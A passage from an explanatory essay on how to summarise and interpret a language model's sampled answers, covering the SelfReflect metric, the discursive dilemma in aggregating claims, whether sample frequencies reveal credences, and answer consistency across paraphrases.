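Nobody can compute these quantities directly for free text, so Kirchhof and colleagues approximate them with a fill-in-the-blank test. They sample a new answer from the model and hide one of its words. A second language model, the judge, then predicts the hidden word twice from the question and the rest of the new answer, once with the summary added and once with 50 sampled answers added instead. If the summary is ideal, the two predictions should match.

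In their illustration, the question is who was the first prime minister of Australia, and the judge has to complete "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." The candidate summary gives Edmund Barton a 70% chance and mentions Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as alternatives. The judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 after reading the summary and 0.78 after reading the samples, so the summary slightly understates how often the model names him. (The real Deakin was called Alfred. The summary is right to repeat the error, because it describes the model's answers and not Australian history.)

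The score for each blank is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, which is how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Lower scores are better. Kirchhof and colleagues repeat this for 50 new answers to each question, hiding each word in turn except common ones such as "the", and average the distances over 1,000 questions per dataset. They also prove that if the predictions match for every hidden word, and no word has a probability of exactly zero, the summary is ideal.

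One test of the SelfReflect score compared good summaries of sampled answers with degraded versions, both written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the degraded version contained altered facts, SelfReflect scored the good summary higher in 98.8% of pairs, and a model asked to rate the summaries did so in 98.3%. Other degraded versions were "almost-good" summaries, which contained only accurate statements but left out some of the possibilities and details. SelfReflect scored the good summary higher in 93.2% of these pairs, while the model judge rated it higher in 47.3%, which is no better than chance.

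Kirchhof and colleagues also compared summaries that described each possibility's likelihood in words with summaries that gave only the majority answer. SelfReflect rated the fuller summary better in 85% of pairs, but the model judge did so in only 19%. A tester who asks a chatbot whether a summary is faithful may therefore choose one that leaves out the minority answers.

The advantage was smaller or absent in other tests. For multiple-choice questions, where the correct percentages are known, the model judge tracked the quality of individual summaries slightly better than SelfReflect (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.65). In a study with human raters, SelfReflect agreed with the majority preference about as well as the raters agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, SelfReflect scored 0.69, the raters 0.72 and the model judge 0.52.

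A SelfReflect score means little on its own and is useful mainly for comparing summaries. The metric doesn't penalise length, so pasting all 50 samples together would probably score very well. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting a summary's length too. They write of what a model "believes" or "deems possible", but explain in a footnote that they only mean the answers it could give if sampled repeatedly. A summary that is faithful in this sense supports a frequency report, but doesn't justify attributing a belief to the model.

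### Asking the model to summarise itself

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether 20 models could describe their own answer distributions without repeated sampling, using three sets of factual questions. They asked each ordinary chat model to summarise all the possible answers, with and without first reasoning about them, and asked the reasoning models to reason and then summarise. For comparison, they scored the *greedy* answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step. This is a demanding baseline because it is the best possible summary whenever the model always gives the same answer.

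The table gives the scores of four of the models, in thousandths.

| Model | Greedy answer | Asked for a summary | Reasoned, then summarised | Summarised 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Summaries that the models wrote unaided were usually worse than the greedy answer. They improved on it for only three of the 16 ordinary chat models, all fairly small, and by at most two points. The four reasoning models did no better, and QwQ 32B's score worsened from 96 to 105.

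The summaries often listed answers that the model would hardly ever give. For 54% of questions, the samples from Qwen2.5 72B all gave the same answer, but in two-thirds of those cases its reasoned summary listed several. When the samples disagreed, the summary listed several answers 85% of the time. A summary that lists several answers is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers vary.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. When Kirchhof and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 good summaries, its scores improved only on the training questions, which suggests it had memorised particular summaries. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

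Nearly all the models' scores improved when the researchers first drew 10 or 20 samples from a model, then put them into its context and asked it to summarise them. Ten samples gave most of the benefit. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored slightly better than those of people who had summarised the same kind of samples (88 compared with 90).

Baan and colleagues also put samples back into the context, but to help a model decide whether to answer a question, ask for clarification or decline. They gave each of six models ten of its own answers to the question. Qwen3-14B was right on 64% of the questions it answered, compared with 43% with the same instructions but no samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most about two percentage points. Much of Qwen3's improvement came from declining questions it would have got wrong. The models still had difficulty telling ambiguous questions from ones they couldn't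 answer.

Asking a model "What answers might you give to this question?" is a poor substitute for sampling its answers. The reply is itself one output, and someone has to compare it with actual answers before treating it as a description of them.

### Majorities that contradict each other

When outputs are longer than a single answer, splitting them into claims and reporting those that most samples make can produce a badly wrong summary, even if every sample is internally consistent.

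Suppose a tester draws 30 short essays about Hisarlik, the site in Turkey that many archaeologists identify with Troy. Let P be "the city at Hisarlik was Homer's Troy" and Q be "an enemy army destroyed the city at Hisarlik". Ten essays assert both. Ten say that the city was Homer's Troy but that an earthquake destroyed it. The last ten say that an enemy army destroyed it but that it was not Homer's Troy.

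| Essays | P: it was Homer's Troy | Q: an army destroyed it | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (20 of 30) | yes (20 of 30) | no (20 of 30) |

A tester who takes a majority vote on each claim will report a contradiction that appears in none of the essays: that the city was Homer's Troy, that an army destroyed it, and that these two claims are not both true.

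If the tester leaves out the third column, the contradiction disappears but the summary is still misleading. "The model says that Hisarlik was Homer's Troy and that an army destroyed it" looks like a position that two-thirds of the essays take, but only a third do. Reporting the frequency of each claim doesn't solve this, because if each claim appears in 20 of 30 essays, anywhere from 10 to 20 essays could make both. The separate frequencies are therefore not an ideal summary in Kirchhof and colleagues' sense. Someone who had only the frequencies might guess that an essay asserting P has a two-thirds chance of asserting Q, while someone who had read the essays would know that the chance is one half.

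Philosophers call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. It first attracted attention in the study of courts, where it is known as the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the first does, and the third thinks only the second does. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that the defendant is not liable. The court's decision depends on whether it counts votes on the conditions or on the conclusion.

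A majority can also accept every premise of an argument when nobody accepts its conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees voting on whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety guard. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each employee rejects a different premise, each premise has a two-to-one majority, but all three vote against the sacrifice.

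Drawing more samples does not necessarily prevent a contradiction. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) show that as the number of votes n grows, the worst-case probability of a contradiction is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or does not approach zero, depending on how the votes are distributed. The essays are an example of the last case. If each of the three positions has a probability of one third, a larger sample will bring the shares closer to two-thirds for P, two-thirds for Q and one third for both together, and the contradiction becomes almost certain.

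### The impossibility result

List and Pettit prove that no rule of a very general kind, including the majority rule, can avoid the problem. Their theorem applies when at least two people judge a set of claims that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q", and each person's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logic. No rule for combining those judgments can then meet all of the following conditions, which the table restates for samples.

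| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rational samples. |
| Anonymity | All samples count equally, so their order makes no difference. |
| Systematicity | The result for a claim depends only on what the samples say about that claim, and in the same way for every claim. |
| Completeness | For each claim, the result includes either the claim or its negation. |
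| Consistency | The result never includes both a claim and its negation. |
| Deductive closure | The result includes every claim under consideration that follows from the others it includes. |

The 30 essays show why. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the rule can depend only on how many essays accept a claim. Twenty accept P, 20 accept Q and 20 accept "not both P and Q", so the rule must treat these three claims alike. If it accepts all three, closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts the third. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which also contradict each other. The same problem arises for any rule based on these counts, including a simple majority or a 90% threshold.

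Any remedy therefore has to give up at least one condition, and the choice is easier for a tester than for a court. A court has to decide whether the defendant is liable, but a tester can report that the outputs were divided, so completeness is the natural condition to drop. Systematicity is also easy to doubt, since it prevents a tester from considering which claims occur together.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) relaxes universal domain instead. It shows that the problem disappears if the samples can be lined up so that, for every claim, those that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. Essays about Troy might line up this way if they differed only in how much of Homer's account they accepted, and the majority view would then match that of the middle essay. The 30 essays above can't be lined up like this. Those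 that accept both P and Q would have to go between the other two groups, so the essays that accept "P and Q" would have essays that reject it on both sides. A tester can check for such an ordering after sampling but can't count on finding one.

### High enough thresholds

If no sample contradicts itself, two contradictory claims can't both have a majority, because more than half of the samples would accept each claim and at least one sample would have to accept both. De Haan's *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) uses this argument to show that majority voting gives consistent results when all the conflicts are between pairs of claims. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2018) shows that consistency is guaranteed only in that case. A summary made by majority vote therefore can't give two different dates for the fall of Troy, but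 it can include three claims that can't all be true even though any two of them can.

The same argument gives a safe threshold for larger conflicts. A set of claims is *minimally inconsistent*, as Grossi defines it in a tutorial on judgment aggregation, if the claims contradict each other but removing any one of them would end the contradiction. An example is the set P, Q and "not both P and Q". Let k be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set among the claims under consideration, and suppose the tester reports a claim only if more than (k − 1)/k of the samples make it. Then each reported claim is missing from fewer than 1/k of the samples. For any k reported claims, fewer than all the samples are missing at least one, so at least one sample makes all k. Since that sample is consistent, those claims can't contradict each other.

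*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves general results of this kind, including for rules with different thresholds for different claims. For the essays, k is 3, and a claim must appear in more than two-thirds of them to be reported. Each of the three conflicting claims appears in exactly two-thirds, so the tester would report none of them.

The required threshold rises quickly with the number of claims. Suppose a tester splits ten biographies of the same person into claims and finds ten claims that each appear in nine biographies. Each biography may deny a different one of the ten, so that all ten biographies reject the claims' conjunction. Even a threshold of 85% would then allow a contradictory report, containing all ten claims and the denial of their conjunction. These 11 statements form a minimally inconsistent set, so the safe threshold is 10/11, or about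 91%.

A high threshold guarantees that the reported claims are consistent, but not that many samples make all of them. With a threshold of two-thirds, a tester could report P and Q at 70% each when only 40% of the samples assert both. The report would not include "P and Q", but readers will combine the two claims themselves.

The guarantee also depends on dividing by all the samples, including those that don't mention the claim. Suppose a third of the essays assert only P, a third assert only Q, and a third assert only that P and Q are not both true. Every essay that mentions a claim then supports it, so a tester who ignores omissions would report all three claims, which contradict each other. The guarantee also requires each sample to be consistent, which the tester has to check because a long output can contradict itself.

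### Premises first

A group can also vote on some claims, the premises, and derive the rest. List and Pettit call this the premise-driven approach. In the contract case, the court would vote on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, find a majority for both, and hold the defendant liable. The result is always consistent if the premises don't constrain one another, because all the other claims are deduced from them.

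This may be a reasonable way for a court to show that its decision follows from its stated reasons, but it can misdescribe a model. A tester who applied it to the 30 essays would report that Homer's Troy fell to an enemy army, which contradicts 20 of them. If the outputs followed the pattern of the three employees, the tester would attribute to the model a conclusion it never gave. The result also depends on which claims the tester treats as premises. A tester who started from P and "not both P and Q" would conclude that no army destroyed the city.

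Premises can also be conditional. Dietrich and List give an example in which a majority holds that a country has no weapons of mass destruction, a majority holds that some action is right if and only if the country has them, and a majority holds that the action is right. When a chatbot gives advice, its outputs will often contain a fact, a rule and a recommendation like these. If a summary takes each from a different majority, its recommendation may contradict its fact and rule.

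### Whole positions and representative samples

De Haan describes several rules that choose a complete and consistent position instead of deciding claims one at a time. The *median* rule picks the consistent position that differs from the fewest individual judgments in the samples. The *ranked agenda* rule accepts claims from most to least supported, skipping any that conflict with those already accepted.

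These rules always give a consistent result, but it may be a position that no sample took. For example, if three biographies each deny a different one of three unrelated claims about a person's life and accept the other two, the median rule accepts all three claims. That position differs from each biography on only one claim, but it matches none of them. For the 30 essays, the median rule gives a three-way tie between the positions the essays take. That result is fair, but it was already clear from the table of counts.

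In *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, Porello (2017) proposes keeping the majority rule and judging its results by a weaker logic, in which the accepted claims no longer produce a contradiction. But readers of a report about a model will draw ordinary inferences from it, so they could still be misled.

The simplest way to avoid inventing a position is to quote one sample in full. Its claims occurred together in an actual output, so any contradiction in the report was already in that output. The tester can avoid picking a favourite by fixing the selection rule in advance, such as choosing the sample most similar to all the others. Baan and colleagues describe a related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects the output that best represents the whole set. Like self-consistency, it is a way of choosing a good answer for a user, but the idea also suits a report.

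One sample is still only an output report, and even the most typical biography may contain a date that appears in none of the others. The tester can mark each claim in that biography with the number of samples that assert it, deny it or leave it out. If the samples fall into a few distinct positions, as the 30 essays do, it is better to give one example of each position and the number of samples that take it: "Ten essays said that Homer's Troy fell to an army, ten that it fell to an earthquake, and ten that an army destroyed the city but that it wasn't Homer's Troy."

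## Does the share of samples show how strongly a model believes something?

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times, in one context, whether the Trojan War was a historical event, and it answers "yes" 80 times. Researchers often use counts like this to infer a model's *credence*, the philosophical term for a degree of confidence in a claim. By this method, the model's credence that the war was a historical event would be 80%. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies when asked who directed *Fight Club*. The same method would put its confidence that he did at about 95%.

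Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to a model generally mean this literally. A credence in this sense is a mental state that helps explain behaviour, so it can't simply be the share of samples that give a particular answer. They find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. They then ask whether sampling would reveal a model's credences if it had any.

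### The settings change the share

If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The share of "yes" answers also depends on the temperature and the sampling method, which the user chooses. Changing the temperature changes the share, but it shouldn't change what the model believes, because the weights stay the same.

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", each a single token, and that "yes" has a probability of 80% at T = 1. The odds are then 4 to 1. Dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T:

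$$\frac{P_T(\text{yes})}{P_T(\text{no})} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{1/T} = 4^{1/T}$$

At T = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of "yes", a probability of 94%. At T = 2 they are 2 to 1, or 67%. As T approaches 0, the probability of "yes" approaches 100%.

Temperature can change which answer appears most often. Suppose that at T = 1, five tokens meaning yes, such as "Yes", "Indeed" and "Certainly", have a probability of 12% each, and "No" has the other 40%. About 60% of samples will then mean yes at T = 1, but nearly all will be "No" when T is close to 0.

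| Temperature | Share of yes answers: one token at 80% | Share of yes answers: five tokens at 12% each |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 73% |

In the last column, "No" is the most common answer at low temperatures because it is the most probable single token, even though answers that mean yes together have most of the probability at T = 1.

Top-p sampling causes a similar problem. Keeling and Street point out that a value of p close to 0 almost guarantees consistent answers. In the case where one "yes" token has a probability of 80%, any p below 0.8 removes "no", so the model answers "yes" every time.

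### Temperature 1 and no truncation

Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at T = 1 and top-p with p = 1 avoids the distortion. Developers typically train models at T = 1, and p = 1 removes no tokens, so the samples follow the probabilities that the model learned.

The share of samples only recovers the model's output probabilities. We would still need a reason to think that a model with a credence of 80% in a claim will assert it in 80% of samples. Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would ensure this, though they leave open that someone may find one.

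People don't vary their answers in proportion to their confidence. A forecaster who is 70% sure it will rain tomorrow, and who must answer "yes" or "no", will say "yes" every time she is asked, not seven times in ten. If a model answered the same way, a unanimous "yes" would be compatible with any credence above 50%.

An answer's share can also be much lower than the model's credence. A model asked to name a French city might say "Lyon" only 40% of the time, even with full credence that Lyon is a French city. The *Fight Club* example avoids this problem because the film has only one director.

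It is also unclear what the learned probabilities are probabilities of. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how text continues, so a probability of 80% for "yes" estimates how likely the next word is to be "yes". If most people who write about a question make the same mistake, a good predictor will repeat it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to fit the text, whether or not the text is true. They think further training for truthfulness may turn some of those states into beliefs.

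That further training also changes the output probabilities, so they are no longer just estimates of how text continues. Keeling and Street's reason for preferring T = 1 therefore applies best to the models that, according to Hofweber and colleagues, have no beliefs to measure.

### Counting only assent and dissent

Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition of credence for language models that uses the output probabilities directly. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". We do the same for the replies that dissent, and ignore the rest. If as(p) and ds(p) are the two totals, the model's credence in p is

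$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

This measure of credence counts only assent and dissent, because a model may avoid a question for reasons unrelated to whether it believes p. Suppose a model assents with probability 60%, dissents with probability 10% and refuses to answer with probability 30%. By this measure, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. Using the assent probability alone would give 0.60, which treats every refusal as a "no".

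The ratio doesn't show how often the model neither assents nor dissents. A model that assents 6% of the time, dissents 1% of the time and otherwise refuses also gets 0.86, so a tester who reports the ratio should give all three percentages. The ratio also depends on the temperature. If the 60% and the 10% are each the probability of a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the odds from 6:1 to 36:1 and the credence from 0.86 to 0.97.

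Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it because it ignores hedged answers. "Probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim, so counting only "yes" and "no" seems arbitrary. If the remaining 30% of answers in the example were "I doubt it" instead of refusals, the ratio would still be 0.86, but counting them as dissent would reduce it to 0.60. Keeling and Street also see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into a single number.

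Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credences. That question would make little sense if the hedges helped determine the credences. This is a good reason to keep the two apart, but it doesn't show that the ratio gives the right credence when hedges are common.

Another difficulty is that a model's credences in a claim and in its negation need not add up to 1. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests could have a credence of 0.86 that there was a Trojan War and 0.70 that there wasn't. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and say it would count against the model's rationality, not against their definition. A sceptic could reply that the ratio measures a tendency to agree.

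They limit the proposal to "revealed belief", the belief that a model's answers express, so it doesn't cover a model that lies. They also treat the link between the probability of "yes" and strength of belief as natural and don't test it. But they say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up in light of new evidence, which suggests a test. In the invented Trojan War table, all 20 answers to the plain question were "yes", so the estimated ratio, and therefore the credence, would be 1. After a user simply insisted that the war was legend, only 4 of 20 answers were "yes". If the other 16 really changed position, a credence of 1 was a poor guide to how firmly the model would hold to its answer.

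### Tuned models often settle on one answer

Post-training (tuning) may also produce high shares. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on survey questions with five possible answers. Each prompt asked the model to answer as a person of a given race, sex, age, education, income and party. The researchers ran each of 100 person-question pairs 50 times at T = 1. The model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 pairs, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time for 80 pairs.

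This is a serious problem for researchers who use models to simulate a population, because real people who fit the same description disagree with each other. It is less clearly a mistake when a model simulates one person, who might well give the same answer every time.

The paper's other tests are more revealing here because their prompts have no correct answer for the model to believe. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls, and it would make no sense to say that it was 78% confident in 42. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also each returned one number disproportionately often.

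When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. The scores for A and B differed by 14.75, which means odds of about 2.5 million to 1 in favor of A at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, the odds would still be about 1,600 to 1. A temperature of about 17 would produce the 70/30 split.

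To find out whether tuning was responsible, the researchers compared three small models with their untuned versions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The untuned versions had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, and the tuned ones 0.34 to 0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a version from every stage of training, the error rose at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Extra training on computer code without instructions did not have this effect.

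Much of the unanimity also depended on presenting the question in one particular way. When the researchers varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description, the average entropy of the answers rose from 0.145 nats to about 0.56. Varying only spacing, punctuation and an opening phrase raised it by 0.003 nats.

The paper doesn't cover factual recall, and tuned models can give widely varying answers about obscure facts.

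### Training a model to sample a stated distribution

Further training can partly undo this concentration. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model. For a coin with a stated 0.005 probability of heads, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Further training lowered that to 0.041, still about eight times the stated probability.

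The training compares each sample with the others in its group. For one prompt, the software draws 64 samples and gives each a reward of

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where q(x_i) is the target probability of the sample's outcome and p̂₋ᵢ(x_i) is the share of the other 63 samples with the same outcome. If 41 of the 64 samples are heads, each of them gets 2 × (0.005 − 40/63), or about −1.26. Each of the 23 tails gets 2 × (0.995 − 22/63), or about 1.29. Training then makes heads less likely and tails more likely.

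The improvement carried over to new tasks, though not fully. On five families of distributions absent from training, the median error fell from 0.589 to 0.376, after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would show by chance. Scores on two standard tests of general ability hardly changed. In a second experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on drawing balls from urns and on opinion surveys from different countries. Its errors also fell when the prompts did not state the probabilities and the model had to work them out from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country.

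Arabi and colleagues' training resembles the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing, since it makes frequencies follow probabilities. But the probabilities describe a coin, an urn or a group of people, and the model's task is to imitate a random draw. If an urn holds seven red balls and three blue ones, a well-trained model should answer "red" in 70% of simulated draws, but every time when asked which colour is more likely. Both frequencies fit the same belief about the urn, so a frequency reveals the belief only when we know what task the model is performing. Arabi and colleagues didn't test whether their training makes the frequencies of ordinary factual answers track anything like a credence.

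### Confidence stated in words

A tester can also ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that a single reply is still only one sample, and another run might give a different figure. They allow that repeated replies may be more informative. If nearly all of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, we might infer a credence of about 95%, much as we would for a person whose stated confidence varies slightly from day to day. But this also infers a credence from a distribution of outputs, so it needs the same missing mechanism.

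A model's stated confidence often differs from the share of samples that give the same answer. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertive a model's explanations sounded with a separate measure of its internal certainty, using political statements that journalists had fact-checked. The two were weakly related, and the explanations often sounded far too assertive when certainty was low.

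In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to hedge their answers to match their confidence. They define a model's confidence in an answer as the share of other samples that don't contradict it. For each training question, they drew ten samples, calculated this share for each answer, and rewrote the answer with a matching hedge. For example, "likely" meant a share between 55% and 70%, and "certain" meant more than 90%. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.

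They score each answer as 1 − |D − C|, where D is a number for how confident its wording is and C is the share of samples that support it. A flat assertion that only 40% of samples support would score about 0.4. They average the scores within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands, so that a model whose wording is unrelated to its sampled frequencies gets about 0.5.

| Model | Before training | Asked to express uncertainty | After training |
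|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Before training, the models' wording gave almost no indication of how often they would repeat an answer, and asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little. The training made the wording a considerably better indicator and changed the answers little. The 13B model did almost as well on two other sets of questions.

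These models were already instruction-tuned, but their samples often disagreed. After training, the 13B model labeled about a third of its answers to the test questions "impossible", the hedge for a share of 10% or less, and another fifth "almost impossible". One sample reads "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A person who believed that would be unlikely to offer his name as the answer, so the sentence makes more sense as a report that the model seldom gives this answer.

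Eikema and colleagues call the sampled frequencies the model's "beliefs", and by their definition the trained hedges are faithful to those beliefs. The hedges help a user who sees only one reply judge whether another run would agree with it. But the match between hedges and frequencies is not evidence that the frequencies measure credences, because the training produced that match.

If a model did answer like the forecaster, this training could make its hedges worse. A model with a credence of 60% might say "probably yes" in every sample. No sample would contradict the others, so the training would teach it to say "certain". Eikema and colleagues warn that a trained model can still be confidently wrong.

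### What a unanimous result shows

Suppose all 20 answers to the plain Trojan War question are "yes". At T = 1 without truncation, the earlier calculation gives an upper limit of about 14% for the probability of any other answer. The same result at T = 0.5 is weaker evidence that the model favors "yes", because in the simple case with two one-token answers, a 14% chance of "no" at T = 0.5 corresponds to about 29% at T = 1. With top-p sampling, 20 matching answers may show only that the settings removed the alternatives.

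If every sample says "yes", the next user who asks the same question in the same context, at the same settings, will probably also be told "yes". Unanimity may also be a reason to trust the answer, since Farquhar and colleagues found that low semantic entropy was linked to correct answers. But that link could hold even if the models had no credences.

We would expect the same 20 answers whether the model strongly believed the war happened, leaned only slightly towards "yes" but always gave the likelier answer, or had no belief about the matter and had learned a standard reply in tuning. More samples from the same context can't distinguish these explanations, because all three would produce more of the same answer. A tester could learn more by giving the model evidence that the war didn't happen and seeing whether its answers change, or by inferring a degree of belief from its answers to many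 different questions.

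## How much do a model's answers change from one context to another?

To report what a model asserts across contexts, a tester has to vary the context, see which answers change, and decide which of them should have changed. Sampling one prompt twenty times isn't enough, even if all the answers match, because the model might answer differently in Greek, or after a user has insisted that the Trojan War was pure legend.

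### Which changes should move an answer?

We can sort changes of context by the reason, if any, that they give for a new answer.

| Change of context | Example | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving change | A paraphrase, a translation, a new order of options | The answer depended on how someone asked, which counts against a cross-context report |
| New evidence | An excavation report from Hisarlik | The model took the evidence into account, as it should if the evidence is good |
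| Social pressure | An insult, or the same objection repeated | The model gave way without a reason |
| Role or supposition | "Suppose the war never happened" | The model is playing along, so its position may not have changed |

One message can belong in several rows. Translating a question usually doesn't change its answer, but if a user asks in Japanese whether it was rude to refuse a gift, a model may reasonably answer by Japanese customs. "Are you sure?" is a request to check the answer, even though it contains no information about Troy, so a model that finds a mistake in its arithmetic should correct it.

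The hardest case is a user who confidently says that the model is wrong. The user's assertion can be evidence, since people learn much of what they know by being told, but testers often treat it only as pressure. How much it should change the model's answer depends on how reliable such assertions are and how sure the model was beforehand. Suppose users are three times as likely to call a claim false when it is false as when it is true. If the model starts out 95% confident in the claim, the odds fall from 19:1 to about 6:1, and its confidence falls to 86%, so it should still answer "yes". If it starts out 60% confident, the odds fall from 3:2 to 1:2, and "no" becomes the better answer.

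The same objection from a user can justify a new answer to one question and not to another. On some subjects, such as their own job or allergies, users are a better source than the model. Repeating an objection gives the model almost no new evidence, because it comes from the same person with the same information.

### Paraphrase

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They gave every version to 34 models from 2024 or earlier, keeping the options in the same order and always taking the most probable answer. On average, the models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the question set.

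Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models they tended to be less consistent (−0.51). Several of the weakest models had almost identical scores of about 24% on questions with four options, as we would expect if they picked the same option number every time. A model that did this would look perfectly consistent.

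In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let 13 models answer in their own words. They kept a paraphrase only if it passed two checks, one by a language model and one by an entailment test, that it asked for the same thing as the original. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers again removed random sampling, then labelled each answer to a factual question correct, incorrect or not attempted.

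Average accuracy across the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, but many individual answers changed, as these examples show. The majority figures use the most common label across all the wordings of a question.

| Model and question set | Correct, original wording | Correct, by majority | Majority label differs from original | Label varies between wordings |
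|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 (harder maths) | 79.2% | 79.2% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23% | 39% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 47% |

A stable average can hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After a rewording, it gets six of those wrong and six of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 12 answers have changed. To measure how consistent the model's answers are, a tester needs to add the gains and losses together.

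Faghih and colleagues attribute the stable averages to cancelling errors, but these can't fully explain them. Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right by either count, so nearly all of the 22% in its row must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. The labels also miss some changes, since two different wrong dates both count as "incorrect". They are good enough for measuring reliability, but someone reporting what the model says would want to know that the date changed.

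Removing random sampling has a drawback too, because it hides the size of a change. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer flips, although the two answer distributions are almost the same. A fall from 95% to 5% is recorded the same way. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated samples of each wording.

When a model got the original wording wrong, it often got at least one paraphrase right. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign of knowledge that the original wording didn't elicit. They contrast it with "reliable capability", the share of questions a model gets right in every wording. Both measures depend on how many wordings the tester tries. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right each time would almost always get at least one of six wordings right, but would get all six right only 53% of the time.

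Within the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, though many answers still flipped. The researchers also asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering. Six gave more correct answers, but for five of those six, wrong answers increased more than correct ones. GPT-3.5 went from 9% correct and 40% wrong to 12% correct and 68% wrong, mainly because it declined to answer far less often.

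### Moral and political questions

Many moral and political questions have no agreed answer, so testers check a model's answers for consistency rather than correctness. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues surveyed models' moral preferences in 2023, before current models that reason at length. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that models answered political questions differently depending on whether they had to choose from a list or could reply freely. The same year, Moore, Deshpande and Yang tested models on value-laden questions, varying the paraphrase, topic, format and language.

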